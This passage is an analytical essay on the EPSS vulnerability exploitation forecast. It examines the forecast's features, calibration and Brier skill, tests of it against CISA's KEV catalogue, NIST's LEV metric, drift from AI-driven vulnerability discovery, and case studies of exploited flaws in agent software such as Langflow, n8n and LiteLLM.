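"Remote attackers" and "code execution" describe the flaw itself, and both plausibly influence an attacker's choice. Attackers can exploit a remote flaw from anywhere, and a flaw that lets them run code can give them control of the machine. But such descriptions are weak predictors by themselves. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that, in December 2022, patching every code-execution flaw would have covered 48% of attacked CVEs with an efficiency of 11.4%, nearly three times the base rate. Patching every flaw that an attacker can use without an account would have covered 88.1%, but it would have required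 patching 70% of all CVEs, and the efficiency of 5.1% is barely above the base rate.

Another feature that describes the flaw is the type of weakness. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo, 2024) combined the EPSS scores of all the CVEs with a given weakness to get the probability that attackers would exploit at least one of them within 30 days. Weaknesses with more CVEs mostly had higher probabilities, but there were exceptions. Failure to check that a program has given up its privileges had 19 CVEs and an average probability of 0.51, while faulty integrity checks had 97 CVEs and an average of 0.41. These results aren't independent evidence about attackers, because weakness type is already an input to EPSS.

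The reference count is a proxy that may reflect several things that matter to attackers. Popular products probably attract more advisories, and researchers write more about flaws that look serious. The count also overlaps with exploit code. In the version 3 data, 54,633 CVEs had a reference labelled "exploit", more than twice the number with code in any of the three collections. When features overlap, SHAP divides the credit according to how the trees use them, and removing one feature could push another up the ranking.

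Some features may be consequences of attacks. CISA, for example, adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only after somebody has exploited it. Tweets can also follow attacks. Dumitraș (2015) describes an exploit detector that he and his colleagues built from 2014 data, including 287,717 tweets that named a CVE. The detector was far more precise with features from Twitter than with vulnerability databases alone. But the tweets that help to detect an exploit may be reactions to attacks that have already started.

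FIRST keeps the most direct consequence of exploitation, the sensors' records of recent attacks, out of the daily scores. It uses those records only to train the model. One reason is that the public scores would otherwise reveal data that the partners sell. The other is that when the builders tried adding recent exploitation as a feature, it was so strong that the other features mattered much less. The model then gave low scores to any flaw without a recorded attack, including flaws that attackers might have been using without the sensors detecting it. FIRST calls such a model "reactionary rather than predictive". KEV listings and tweets still give the model some of the same information, but far less of it.

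Exploit code can be a cause of attacks, a proxy for a flaw's appeal to attackers and a consequence of attacks, all at once. Published code saves attackers work. A researcher may also write an exploit because a flaw looks promising, for the same reasons that attract attackers, or reconstruct one from an attack that has already happened. FIRST records when a Metasploit module appears so that it can compare attacks before and after. This helps establish which came first, but an attacker and a module's author may both be responding to the same patch.

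Published exploit code may not work. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a system that tests exploits automatically, points out that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code without verifying that it succeeds. Exploit-DB checks its entries, but GitHub does not, as *Beyond the Surface* (2022) notes. A Leiden thesis by Robin The (2026) counted more than 93,000 GitHub repositories in 2024 that referred to 6,531 CVEs, or about 14 per CVE. The GitHub feature in EPSS version 3 was yes or no, so it did not distinguish a CVE with one careless copy of an exploit from a CVE with a dozen working exploits.

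This matters to anyone who uses EPSS scores in place of attack data. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* includes scores from one and three months after disclosure among its outcomes, and warns that early scores partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks.

### Signals that come before exploitation

A test is more useful to defenders if it uses signals available while there is still time to patch. Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *ThreatLens*, using data from October 2021 to March 2026. For each week, they took CVEs not yet in the KEV catalogue and tried to predict which ones CISA would add within 30 days, using evidence dated up to that week. They tested the models on later weeks and on CVEs not used in training.

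The best model was a simple logistic regression. It placed 80.0% of the future KEV entries in its weekly top 20, compared with 24.7% for a ranking by EPSS and 19.3% for CVSS. The number of security advisories on GitHub had the largest positive weight, followed by the number of public exploits, the EPSS score and the CVSS score. The timing of exploit code also affected the predictions. The signals overlap so much that removing EPSS lowered the 80.0% only to 77.3%, and removing CVSS instead lowered it only to 79.7%.

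The gap between this model and EPSS is smaller than it looks. The researchers trained their model to predict KEV listings, while EPSS predicts any recorded exploitation attempt. They also sampled only 50 unlisted CVEs for each one that CISA later listed, so a typical weekly pool had 510 candidates. Defenders must choose from over 300,000, and a top-20 list drawn from those would miss far more. The median KEV listing in the study's data came 639 days after the CVE was published, so some signals that appeared before the listing may have appeared after the first attack.

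Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues also left out references, the source of EPSS version 3's strongest feature. They couldn't reconstruct what each database entry had contained on a past date, and a reference added after an attack would have revealed the outcome being predicted. The EPSS builders can use references more safely because they track when information appears. Someone starting a new forecast from today's databases would have to leave references out too, or start saving daily copies and wait for a history to build up.

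Much less information is available on the day a CVE is published. *GitHub PoC Early Attention Trend as a Signal for Vulnerability Triage* (Tian, 2025) summarises a classifier by Khanmohammadi and colleagues that uses only what is known on that day, such as the wording of the summary, the product, the size of the vendor and whether the software is open source. The top 30% of CVEs by its score included about 70% of those that attackers later exploited. The top 30% by a simplified imitation of EPSS included 40%, and a random 30% would have included about 30%. The text and the product therefore help predict exploitation before anyone has published an exploit, but a defender using the classifier this way would have to patch 30% of all CVEs and would still miss about 30% of the exploited ones.

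Public discussion can also help. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports on a comparison of 72 early prediction methods, where the most useful inputs were CVE descriptions and discussions on SecurityFocus, a security website. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) cites research that found signals on hacker forums well before formal advisories. In Tian's own experiments, the attention exploit code received on GitHub in the first few days predicted its later attention, which is a weaker result than predicting attacks.

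### Faking the signals

Anyone can try to change a score by posting tweets or creating a repository. Ikar (2024), in *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, a post for the security company Morphisec, tried this on CVE-2017-1235, an old flaw with few tweets and no exploit code on GitHub. Ikar had ChatGPT write tweets about the flaw and created a repository with "exploit" in its name that held one empty Python file. The score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and the flaw moved from the 41st to the 51st percentile of all CVEs.

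Those scores must be percentages. About 88% of CVEs score 10% or less, according to the software company Minimus, so a flaw with a 10% score could not be in the 41st percentile. AUSCERT (2024), an Australian computer emergency team, gives an example from that July in which a score of 0.2% was in the 51st percentile. The fake signals therefore raised the estimated probability by 0.04 percentage points, which is too small to affect any sensible patching rule. The test also covered only one CVE. Ikar concedes that something else could have caused the change, but the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

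The same trick might matter more for a flaw near a patching threshold. Going from 0.1% to 0.14% is a shift of about 0.34 on the additive scale. If the fakes shifted a flaw at 8% by the same amount, its score would rise to 11%, and an organisation that patches everything above 10% would have to patch it. The shift could be larger or smaller, because the effect of a feature depends on the others. An attacker who used the trick on hundreds of flaws could keep defenders busy with decoys.

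An empty file might not pass as an exploit today. Empirical Security's *Finding New Exploits with A Bespoke Model* describes a classifier that estimates whether a GitHub repository contains exploit code. At a threshold of 0.9, it finds 81.3% of the repositories that do, and about one in 83 of those it selects is a mistake. Those error rates come from ordinary repositories, not ones designed to fool it. The classifier looks partly for few updates and little variety in files, which are typical of exploit repositories but also of hasty fakes. It also uses attributes of the code, so a forger would at least have to write something that resembles an exploit, but language models make that easy.

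Jacobs and colleagues considered manipulation in 2023 and had no evidence that anyone had attempted it. They argued that drawing on many separate sources limits what an attacker can achieve by faking one. They also noted that attackers could start deliberately choosing low-scoring flaws if enough defenders put off patching them, but they had seen no sign of this.

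## How well calibrated EPSS is, and how early it warns

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If EPSS is calibrated and gives 1,000 vulnerabilities a score of 10%, the sensors should record attacks on about 100 of them over the next 30 days. The comparisons with CVSS measured how well EPSS ranks attacked CVEs above the rest, not whether its probabilities are accurate. A good ranking is enough for deciding what to patch first. But a hospital deciding whether to take a system offline tonight needs to know whether the chance of attack is 2% or 40%, and it needs to know before the attack happens.

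### Calibration and ranking

A forecast can rank CVEs well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. If someone halved every EPSS score, the order of the CVEs and the precision-recall AUC would stay the same, but probabilities that had been calibrated would be half what they should be. A forecaster who gave every CVE a 4% chance in December 2022 would have been well calibrated, because attackers targeted about 4% of them, but the forecast wouldn't have helped anyone choose which ones to patch.

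The usual check is a calibration plot. The forecaster groups CVEs by score (0 to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on) and plots each group's average score against the share of its CVEs that attackers later targeted. If the forecast is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the scores were too low. Jacobs and colleagues drew this plot for EPSS version 3 using attacks from December 2022, and judged by eye that the line follows the diagonal very closely.

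They wanted calibrated scores partly so that users could combine them. If a server has several flaws with scores p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that attackers will target at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, provided that attacks on different flaws are independent. For fifty flaws at 1% each, that comes to 39%. If the true chances were 2% each, the answer would be 64%, so a small error in each score becomes a large one for the server. (Even the correct figure is the chance that a sensor somewhere records an attack on one of those flaws, not the chance that anyone attacks this server.)

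The coverage and efficiency figures for that month allow a coarse check of the plot.

| EPSS version 3 score | CVEs | Attacked in December 2022 | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or more | 6,720 | 5,280 | 79% |
| 0.088 to 0.36 | 7,300 | 1,100 | 15% |
| Below 0.088 | 178,000 | 1,400 | 0.8% |

Each share falls within the range of scores in its row, as it should if the model is calibrated. But the ranges are wide enough that a model off by a factor of two could also have passed this check.

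### What a Brier score of 0.0162 is worth

The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *y*)² over all CVEs, where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the sensors recorded an attack and 0 if they didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors if the attack comes and 0.81 if it doesn't. Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

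Version 3 had a Brier score of 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low (good)". But a low score is easy to get when the event is rare. Attackers targeted about 8,000 of 192,000 CVEs that month, a base rate *b* of 4.2%. Forecasting the base rate for every CVE gives a score of b(1 − b), or about 0.040, and forecasting 0% for every CVE gives 0.042. Both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, but neither forecast is useful because it rates every CVE as equally likely to be attacked.

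The useful question is how much of that 0.040 the model removes. This is the skill score:

skill = 1 − 0.0162 / 0.040 ≈ 0.59

A skill of 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and 1 means a perfect forecast. The count of 7,780 in the table above gives 0.58. Version 3 therefore removed well over half of the base rate's error, a strong result for one month, though 0.0162 makes it look much more striking than it is.

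It also isn't mainly a result about calibration. Jacobs and colleagues describe a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as the complete lack of it, but the base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.040. With the CVEs sorted into bins of equal score, the Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the month. Resolution measures how much the attack rates in the bins differ from the base rate, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between the points on the calibration plot and the diagonal. A model can get a low score by separating the CVEs well, even if its probabilities are somewhat off.

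Nearly nine tenths of version 3's skill comes from separating the roughly 6,700 CVEs that scored 0.36 or more from the rest, and finer differences in score add little to this measure. A forecast with only two values, 79% for those CVEs and 1.3% for all the others, would have had a Brier score of 0.0187, a skill of 0.52. This slightly overstates the skill of such a forecast, because its two values come from the outcomes themselves.

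### Right on average, wrong for a group

Many of those 6,700 CVEs must be old, because attackers keep using the same flaws for months or years. A model can do well on such a test by learning what long-exploited flaws look like, but defenders mostly want help with recently published ones.

New CVEs barely affect the overall figures. About 25,000 came out in 2022, or 2,100 a month, and a month's worth is 1.1% of the list. If a model gave each of those 2,100 a 1% chance of being exploited and attackers then exploited 3% of them, the error would add less than 0.00001 to the Brier score. On the calibration plot, it would add 42 exploited CVEs to a bin that already had about 1,400. A model could likewise be badly wrong about any small class of CVEs, such as those in software that runs AI agents, without visibly changing the plot.

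EPSS scores can also be wrong for flaws that attackers have already exploited. Mell and Spring (2025) argue in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper, that the scores for these flaws are too low, and they note that FIRST acknowledges this in the EPSS documentation. The scores are too low because FIRST leaves the sensors' recent records out of its daily calculations.

A model that is calibrated overall can still score recently attacked flaws far too low, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's inputs are the same for 100 flaws, so it gives each a score of 10%. Attackers used ten of the flaws last month, and this month they use eight of those ten again, plus two of the other 90. Ten of the 100 flaws are attacked, which matches the scores, so the calibration plot is perfect. But the chance was 80% for the flaws attacked last month and about 2% for the others, so a defender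 who has seen reports of an attack on a flaw should ignore its 10% score.

Version 3 of EPSS uses KEV listings and other traces of attacks as features, so Mell and Spring slightly overstate the problem when they say the model doesn't account for past exploitation. Their advice not to use EPSS alone still holds. A defender who knows that a flaw is on the KEV list shouldn't delay the patch because of a low score.

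Outsiders can't easily check EPSS's calibration, because doing so requires the sensors' attack records, which the data partners don't publish. A member of the EPSS group, writing for CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, says that membership gives no special access either. He calls the process opaque and warns that the supply of donated data could stop if a couple of key members withdrew. Version 3's calibration plot also doesn't show how well later versions are calibrated, because the builders changed the labels for version 4 and recalibrated the probabilities for version 5.

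### Testing EPSS against later KEV listings

Researchers outside the project have mostly tested EPSS against the KEV catalogue, which is public and records when each flaw was added. The most careful test is *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026). It covers CVEs published from 17 March to 31 December 2025 and, as a separate cohort, those from the first quarter of 2026. For each CVE, Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores that a defender would have seen 30 days after publication, and removed the flaws that CISA had already listed. They then used each system's scores to select 5% of the remaining CVEs, and counted how many of the flaws that CISA listed over the next 180 days were in the selection. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

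Selecting 5% of the 2025 cohort meant choosing 1,919 of 38,368 CVEs. CISA later listed 40 CVEs from the cohort. The EPSS selection included 16 of them and the CVSS selection included 5, while a random 5% would be expected to include 2. For early 2026, there were only 11 later listings, of which the EPSS selection included 3 and the CVSS selection 4.

Thousands of flaws can have the same CVSS score, so the researchers needed a rule for breaking ties. In 2025, 3,743 CVEs tied at 9.8 for 1,678 remaining places, and the researchers gave those places to the flaws published first. They also calculated the best and worst results CVSS could have had if they had broken the ties differently.

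| Cohort and day of decision | Later KEV listings | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Possible range for CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, day 30 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| Early 2026, day 30 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 2025, day 7 | 60 | 23 | 14 | 8 to 21 |
| Early 2026, day 7 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1 to 6 |

EPSS's lead in 2025 holds however ties are broken. The early 2026 result does depend on the ties, and a difference of one case out of 11 is too small to be meaningful. EPSS missed most of the CISA-listed flaws in both cohorts, 24 of 40 in 2025 and 8 of 11 in early 2026. Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% raised the number it caught from 16 to 20 in 2025 but left it at 3 in 2026. Its selections were also mostly false alarms by this measure, since CISA listed only about one in 120 of the flaws that EPSS picked in 2025.

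The flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo had to leave out matter even more for early warning. CISA had listed 70 flaws from the 2025 cohort by day 7 and 92 by day 30, but added only 40 in the next 180 days. So of the flaws listed within seven months, more than half were listed in the first week and more than two thirds in the first month. No score at day 30 could have warned of the flaws listed in that first month.

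CVE-2025-68613 shows EPSS at its best. The flaw was published on 19 December 2025. A week later its EPSS score was only 3.5%, but that was enough to put it in the top 5% of CVEs of the same age. By day 30 the score was 64%. CISA listed the flaw on 11 March 2026, so a defender who followed EPSS had almost two months' warning. By then, the flaw had dropped out of the CVSS selection because its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 when NIST's own assessment replaced an outside one.

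### How low the scores were

Koscinski and colleagues looked for earlier EPSS scores for all 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue at the time. For each flaw, they took the score at the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024 and kept the highest one from before CISA listed it. That score was at least 50% for 244 flaws (19.9%) and at least 90% for 102 (8.3%). Another 275 (22.4%) had no score from before the listing.

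Some of those 275 entries probably lack a score because of the method, since a flaw that CISA lists in the same month it comes out has no score at the start of any earlier month. Among the 951 entries with a score, about 26% had reached 50%. The period also covers three versions of EPSS, the first of which predicted attacks over a one-year period, so the results don't describe any one model.

The same researchers compared scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft fixed between April and July 2024. Thirteen were in the KEV catalogue. On 9 July, nine of the thirteen had EPSS scores below 10%, three had no score yet, and one had a score between 70% and 80%. Twelve of the thirteen had CVSS scores of 7 or more, but more than half of all 600 flaws had CVSS scores about as high.

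Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, studied only version 3, using flaws that CISA listed between March 2023 and July 2024. Results for the 90 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more depended heavily on age. All but two of the 33 from 2022 or earlier had high EPSS scores before the listing. Of the 57 newer ones, 42 scored consistently low, mostly below 10%, and six more scored around 36% until their scores jumped the day after the listing. Among all 250 flaws that CISA added in that period, more than two thirds scored below 36% just before they were listed.

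The good result for older flaws overstates how early EPSS warns, because CISA can list a flaw long after attacks begin. A flaw in Apache Flink, CVE-2020-17519, had a score of 90% for more than a year before CISA listed it in May 2024. But researchers at Palo Alto Networks had reported widespread attacks on it between November 2020 and January 2021, so the score was early only relative to the listing. The score can also lag behind public information. For two flaws in Atlassian's Confluence software, exploits were public before the score passed 36%.

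According to the summary in *FORGE*, Gordeychik's *Prediction Meets Patch Queues* (2026) confirms Parla's pattern with flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2025. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* reports on 22 of the 122 flaws added between October 2025 and March 2026, and finds that their scores moved 121 times as much after the listing as before it. That ratio is weak evidence, because Nucleus sells vulnerability management software and the sample is small. KEV listings have also been an input to EPSS since at least version 3, so the listing itself causes part of the rise that follows it.

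### Why these are not tests of calibration

A perfectly calibrated model would also give low scores to many exploited flaws. Suppose 10,000 new CVEs each have a 1% chance of attack, and the model scores each at 1%. Attackers then use about 100 of them. Someone who looks only at those 100 will see that each scored 1% and may conclude that the model failed, although it couldn't have been more accurate with the information available. In December 2022, when the calibration plot looked good, 2,500 of the 7,780 attacked CVEs had scores below 36%.

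Neither Koscinski and colleagues nor Parla tested calibration, which would have required data on unexploited flaws with the same scores as the exploited ones. The 36% threshold was chosen for its F1 score and is not an official line between safe and dangerous flaws.

The catalogue is also a problem. It held 1,228 entries in December 2024, or 0.5% of all CVEs, and Mell and Spring note that it includes a flaw only if it matters to the US government or to critical infrastructure. EPSS predicts any recorded exploitation attempt within 30 days, which is much more common than a listing. Martinuz and Ceravolo say that their test, which uses a 180-day window, doesn't measure calibration. A flaw can also be listed long after the first attack, as happened with Apache Flink.

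Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* presents the EPSS builders' view that EPSS and the KEV will often disagree, because people at CISA vet each KEV entry at one point in time, whereas EPSS learns from continuing activity. The KEV entries with low scores are more often flaws that an attacker can use only from the machine itself, or that don't expose confidential data. In the introduction to JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits*, Jacobs concedes that attackers will exploit some flaws that EPSS rated very low, but argues that, to be fair, EPSS should be compared with the practical alternatives.

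I think this reply fully answers the charge of miscalibration, but it is less useful to a defender who wants to know whether EPSS would have warned him. If attackers exploit a flaw only from the machine itself, a low score may accurately forecast what the sensors will record but poorly predict what attackers will do. Repeating these tests with VulnCheck's catalogue, which *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) puts at 4,599 exploited CVEs, would make the results less dependent on CISA's choices but no less dependent on human reporting.

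### NIST's formula for past exploitation

Mell and Spring turn EPSS around to estimate how likely it is that somebody has already observed exploitation of a CVE. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses only archived EPSS scores. It takes the score at the start of each 30-day window since EPSS first scored the CVE, and combines them like this:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

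Each factor is the chance that a window passed without an attack, so their product is the chance that no attack occurred in any window. If the last window is incomplete, the formula reduces its score in proportion. A flaw with scores of 1%, 2%, 10% and 10% over four windows gets an LEV of 21%.

The sum of all CVEs' LEV values is the expected number of exploited flaws, which the maintainers of a KEV list can compare with the length of their list. For patching, Mell and Spring propose a composite score that is 1 for a flaw on a KEV list and the higher of EPSS and LEV for any other flaw. The composite gives a high score to known exploited flaws that EPSS rates low. But it doesn't forecast exploitation in the next month, because a listed flaw that attackers used in 2021 and then abandoned keeps its score of 1 permanently.

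The multiplication is valid only if the windows are independent, but attackers tend to return to the same flaws, so an attack in one month makes an attack in the next more likely. In the earlier example of 100 identical flaws, attackers hit ten in the first month and ten in the second, but eight were the same, so they hit only 12 different flaws in total. With a score of 10% in both months, the formula gives each flaw an LEV of 19%, which implies that 19 flaws would be attacked.

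The real data suggest a much larger error over longer periods. If each group's attack rate from December 2022 (79%, 15% and 0.8%) were the monthly chance of attack for each CVE in it, and months were independent, attackers would have used about 29,000 different CVEs within a year. The total would still be above 20,000 after allowing for differences within the groups. The sensors had recorded attacks on only 12,243 CVEs in six and a half years.

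Mell and Spring nevertheless present their totals as lower bounds, because EPSS scores are too low for flaws with past attacks. That doesn't follow if the model is calibrated overall. The totals estimate how many flaws have ever been exploited, so they depend only on the chance of a first attack, and scores for flaws that nobody has attacked yet would be too high on average. Mell and Spring say that the margin of error is unknown, and NIST has asked companies with exploitation data to help measure it. Until somebody does, LEV may help to find candidates for a KEV list, but I wouldn't use it to count exploited flaws.

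### Drift

A well calibrated model can become miscalibrated as the world changes, which forecasters call drift. The simplest case is a change in the base rate. Between the tests of EPSS versions 3 and 5, the share of CVEs with recorded attacks fell from about 4% to 2.5%. A model whose scores still averaged 4% would have predicted 1.6 times as many attacked CVEs as were recorded, even if it ranked CVEs as well as before.

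EPSS inputs can also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. Parla reports that under version 2, the score for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, fell by more than 30 percentage points when its exploit module disappeared from Metasploit. The score recovered about 25 days later when the module returned. Removing the "remote" tag from the vulnerability's record lowered the score by another 10 points. Fortinet's sensors were recording heavy attacks while the score was down.

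AI that finds vulnerabilities is a newer source of drift. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave twelve organisations, including Anthropic, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. IBM joined in May. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by Thomas Mosk, compares these firms with Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude and with 26 large firms elsewhere that had no access at first. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms.

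Average EPSS scores one and three months after disclosure showed no significant change relative to either comparison group, though one might expect lower scores for the extra flaws because nobody was attacking them when the AI found them. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.92 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a drop equal to about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.42%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change detectably, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Mosk concludes that the extra flaws looked as dangerous as the earlier ones but that attackers weren't using them.

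The two measurements cover different periods, so they don't show that EPSS now predicts about three times too many attacks on these firms' products, even though they appear to. Nearly all of the decline was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the CVE came out. Before the launch, zero-days made up 1.20 of the 1.42 percentage points. An EPSS score from a month or more after disclosure forecasts the following 30 days, so a fall in attacks before disclosure can't show that it was wrong. There is almost no evidence about attacks after disclosure, because only five of the firms' flaws from the launch period were first exploited after disclosure and within 90 days of it.

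Mosk's figures from before the launch allow a rough check of calibration for new flaws. The firms' flaws had an average score of 0.16% in the second month or so after disclosure, which implies about 0.3% over two months. According to the catalogues Mosk used, attackers first exploited 0.31% of the flaws between one and three months after disclosure. The two figures are close, but the second is based on only about seven exploited flaws. It also leaves out further attacks on flaws that attackers had already exploited, which EPSS is supposed to predict too, so the scores may well have been too low.

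Mosk calls the decline in exploitation only suggestive, because just thirteen firms had access. Still, the mechanism is plausible. EPSS estimates how likely it is that a typical remote code-execution flaw is exploited using data from a period when researchers and attackers found flaws mainly by hand. If AI finds thousands more such flaws but attackers only have time for as many as before, each flaw will be less likely to be attacked on average, and scores based on the old data will be too high.

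AI could also have the opposite effect by making exploits cheap. *FORGE* describes a team of AI agents that built small applications around the vulnerable packages of 603 CVEs and triggered the flaw in 67.8% of them, at $1.50 per CVE. The success rate was about the same whatever the EPSS score. These test applications were made to be exploitable, so the rate for real products would be lower, and most attackers have no reason to exploit everything they can. But EPSS version 3 relied heavily on public exploit code. If anyone can generate an exploit for a couple of dollars, the lack of one on GitHub is much weaker evidence that no attack is coming, and the scores will go wrong first for flaws that EPSS rates low because they have no public exploit.

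## Conventional flaws in agent software that attackers have used

Attackers already exploit ordinary bugs in the software that people use to build, connect and run AI agents. CISA has added at least 14 such bugs to its KEV catalogue since May 2025. Each has a CVE identifier, so EPSS scores it like any other flaw, and forecasting this part of the risk requires no new method. It is harder to know whether a bug's score rises before attacks begin.

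### The entries in CISA's catalogue

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. n8n and Kestra run automated workflows, which can include calls to a language model. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to various models. Starlette is a general Python web framework that LiteLLM and many other AI servers are built on. GPUStack runs models on clusters of graphics chips.

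| Software | CVE | Type of flaw | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication | 5 May 2025 |
| n8n | CVE-2025-68613 | Improper control of dynamically managed code | 11 March 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | 25 March 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | — | By 11 May 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | Origin validation error | 21 May 2026 |
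| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | June 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | — | By 9 July 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | 4 August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | Improper authentication | 2 September 2026 |
| Starlette | CVE-2026-48710 | HTTP request smuggling | 2 September 2026 |
| Kestra | CVE-2026-49869 | Command injection | 2 September 2026 |
| GPUStack | CVE-2026-102895 | Improper authentication | 9 November 2026 |
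| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-40217 | Unprotected alternate channel | 18 November 2026 |

(A dash means that the type is not established.) The table has five Langflow entries, but CISA's catalogue has at least six. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report by a company that pools attack data from its users' machines, counts six in the version of 27 August. CISA's notices and the press coverage identify only five of them by number and date. CISA may have added more in September or earlier in October, but it added none between 28 October and 23 November, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which checks the catalogue every hour.

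Attackers have used more Langflow flaws than the KEV catalogue lists. The flaw named in CrowdSec's title was under attack in August but was not in the catalogue. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September.

Agent software is still a small part of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The catalogue had 1,417 entries in late September 2025, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, showed 1,713 in late July 2026. At least six of the roughly 300 entries added between those dates, or about 2%, were in agent software. Three of the seven added on 2 September were too, but one batch is too small to establish a trend.

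### Langflow: attacked within a day

Langflow lets the owner of a workflow make it public, so that anyone can run it without logging in. The server is supposed to run the version stored in its database, but it also accepted a replacement version from the visitor, according to the advisory quoted in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026). A workflow can contain Python code, and Langflow ran that code with no restrictions, so anyone who could reach the server could take it over.

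Langflow's developers had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login. That fix would not have suited CVE-2026-33017, which affected public workflows that are meant to work without a login.

The Langflow flaw became public on 17 March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that honeypots run by the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it on 18 March. Just under 25 hours after disclosure, an attacker copied sensitive data from one of them. There was reportedly no public exploit code yet, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable part of the server and explained the mistake.

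EPSS scores could have provided almost no warning. They change once a day, so the first one could have appeared at best a few hours before the attack. It would probably also have been low. As a rough guide, the version 1 formula gives −3.98 points, or a 1.8% chance of attack within a year, to a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code and has three references, if its vendor adds no points. That is below the average of 3.7%, though published exploit code would raise the estimate to 7.7%. Later versions use far more information and may well do better.

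The flaw did not reach the top of the EPSS ranking even after CISA confirmed that attackers were using it. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 25 March, according to GCVE (2026), which mirrors CISA's entry. In May, the tracking site fixed-intel showed an EPSS score higher than that of 90.3% of all CVEs, which left roughly 30,000 CVEs with a score at least as high. A defender who patched the top 5% by EPSS and ignored the KEV catalogue would still have left this flaw open in May.

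### n8n: a warning in time

CVE-2025-68613, the flaw for which EPSS gave almost two months' warning, is in n8n, according to the NVD (the US National Vulnerability Database). A step in an n8n workflow can contain a small expression that the server evaluates when the workflow runs. Such an expression could access the environment in which n8n itself runs (SC Media, 2026), so anyone allowed to create or edit a workflow could run commands on the server. Unlike the Langflow attacker, an attacker here needs an account, but an ordinary account is enough.

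The scanning company Censys counted more than 100,000 potentially vulnerable n8n servers in December 2025, and the Shadowserver Foundation counted 24,607 on 5 February 2026. The two organisations may count differently, so the difference doesn't show how many owners had patched.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | The CVE is published |
| 26 December | EPSS score of 0.035 |
| 18 January 2026 | EPSS score of 0.638 |
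| February | Akamai reports that the Zerobot malware targets n8n |
| 3 March | Date of CISA's assessment that exploitation is "active" |
| 11 March | CISA adds the flaw to KEV |
| 8 June | EPSS score of 0.707 |

The December and January scores come from Martinuz and Ceravolo, and the June score comes from thrunt's *n8n Improper Control of Dynamically-Managed Code Resources Vulnerability*. The high January score came at least two weeks before Akamai's report. Nobody has published the date of the first attack, so it is unknown whether the score rose before then. Most of the increase came well before CISA listed the flaw, whereas the scores of many other flaws jumped only after CISA had acted.

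MITRE's CVE record contains the assessment of 3 March. CISA therefore seems to have known about the exploitation at least eight days before it listed the flaw, so there was less warning than the listing date suggests.

Baines, who works for VulnCheck, points out in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* that an attacker without an account can still exploit the flaw by first using another n8n flaw, CVE-2026-21858, to get past the login. He found strong evidence that attackers were exploiting this second flaw, but CISA hadn't listed it when he wrote. More than 14,000 n8n servers were still vulnerable. EPSS scores each CVE separately, and the first flaw's score doesn't show that the second removes its main obstacle.

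Together with two other Langflow entries, the cases show how much the time available for a forecast varies.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Added to KEV | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 28 |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | 19 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 82 |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | 21 May 2026 | 141 to 171 |

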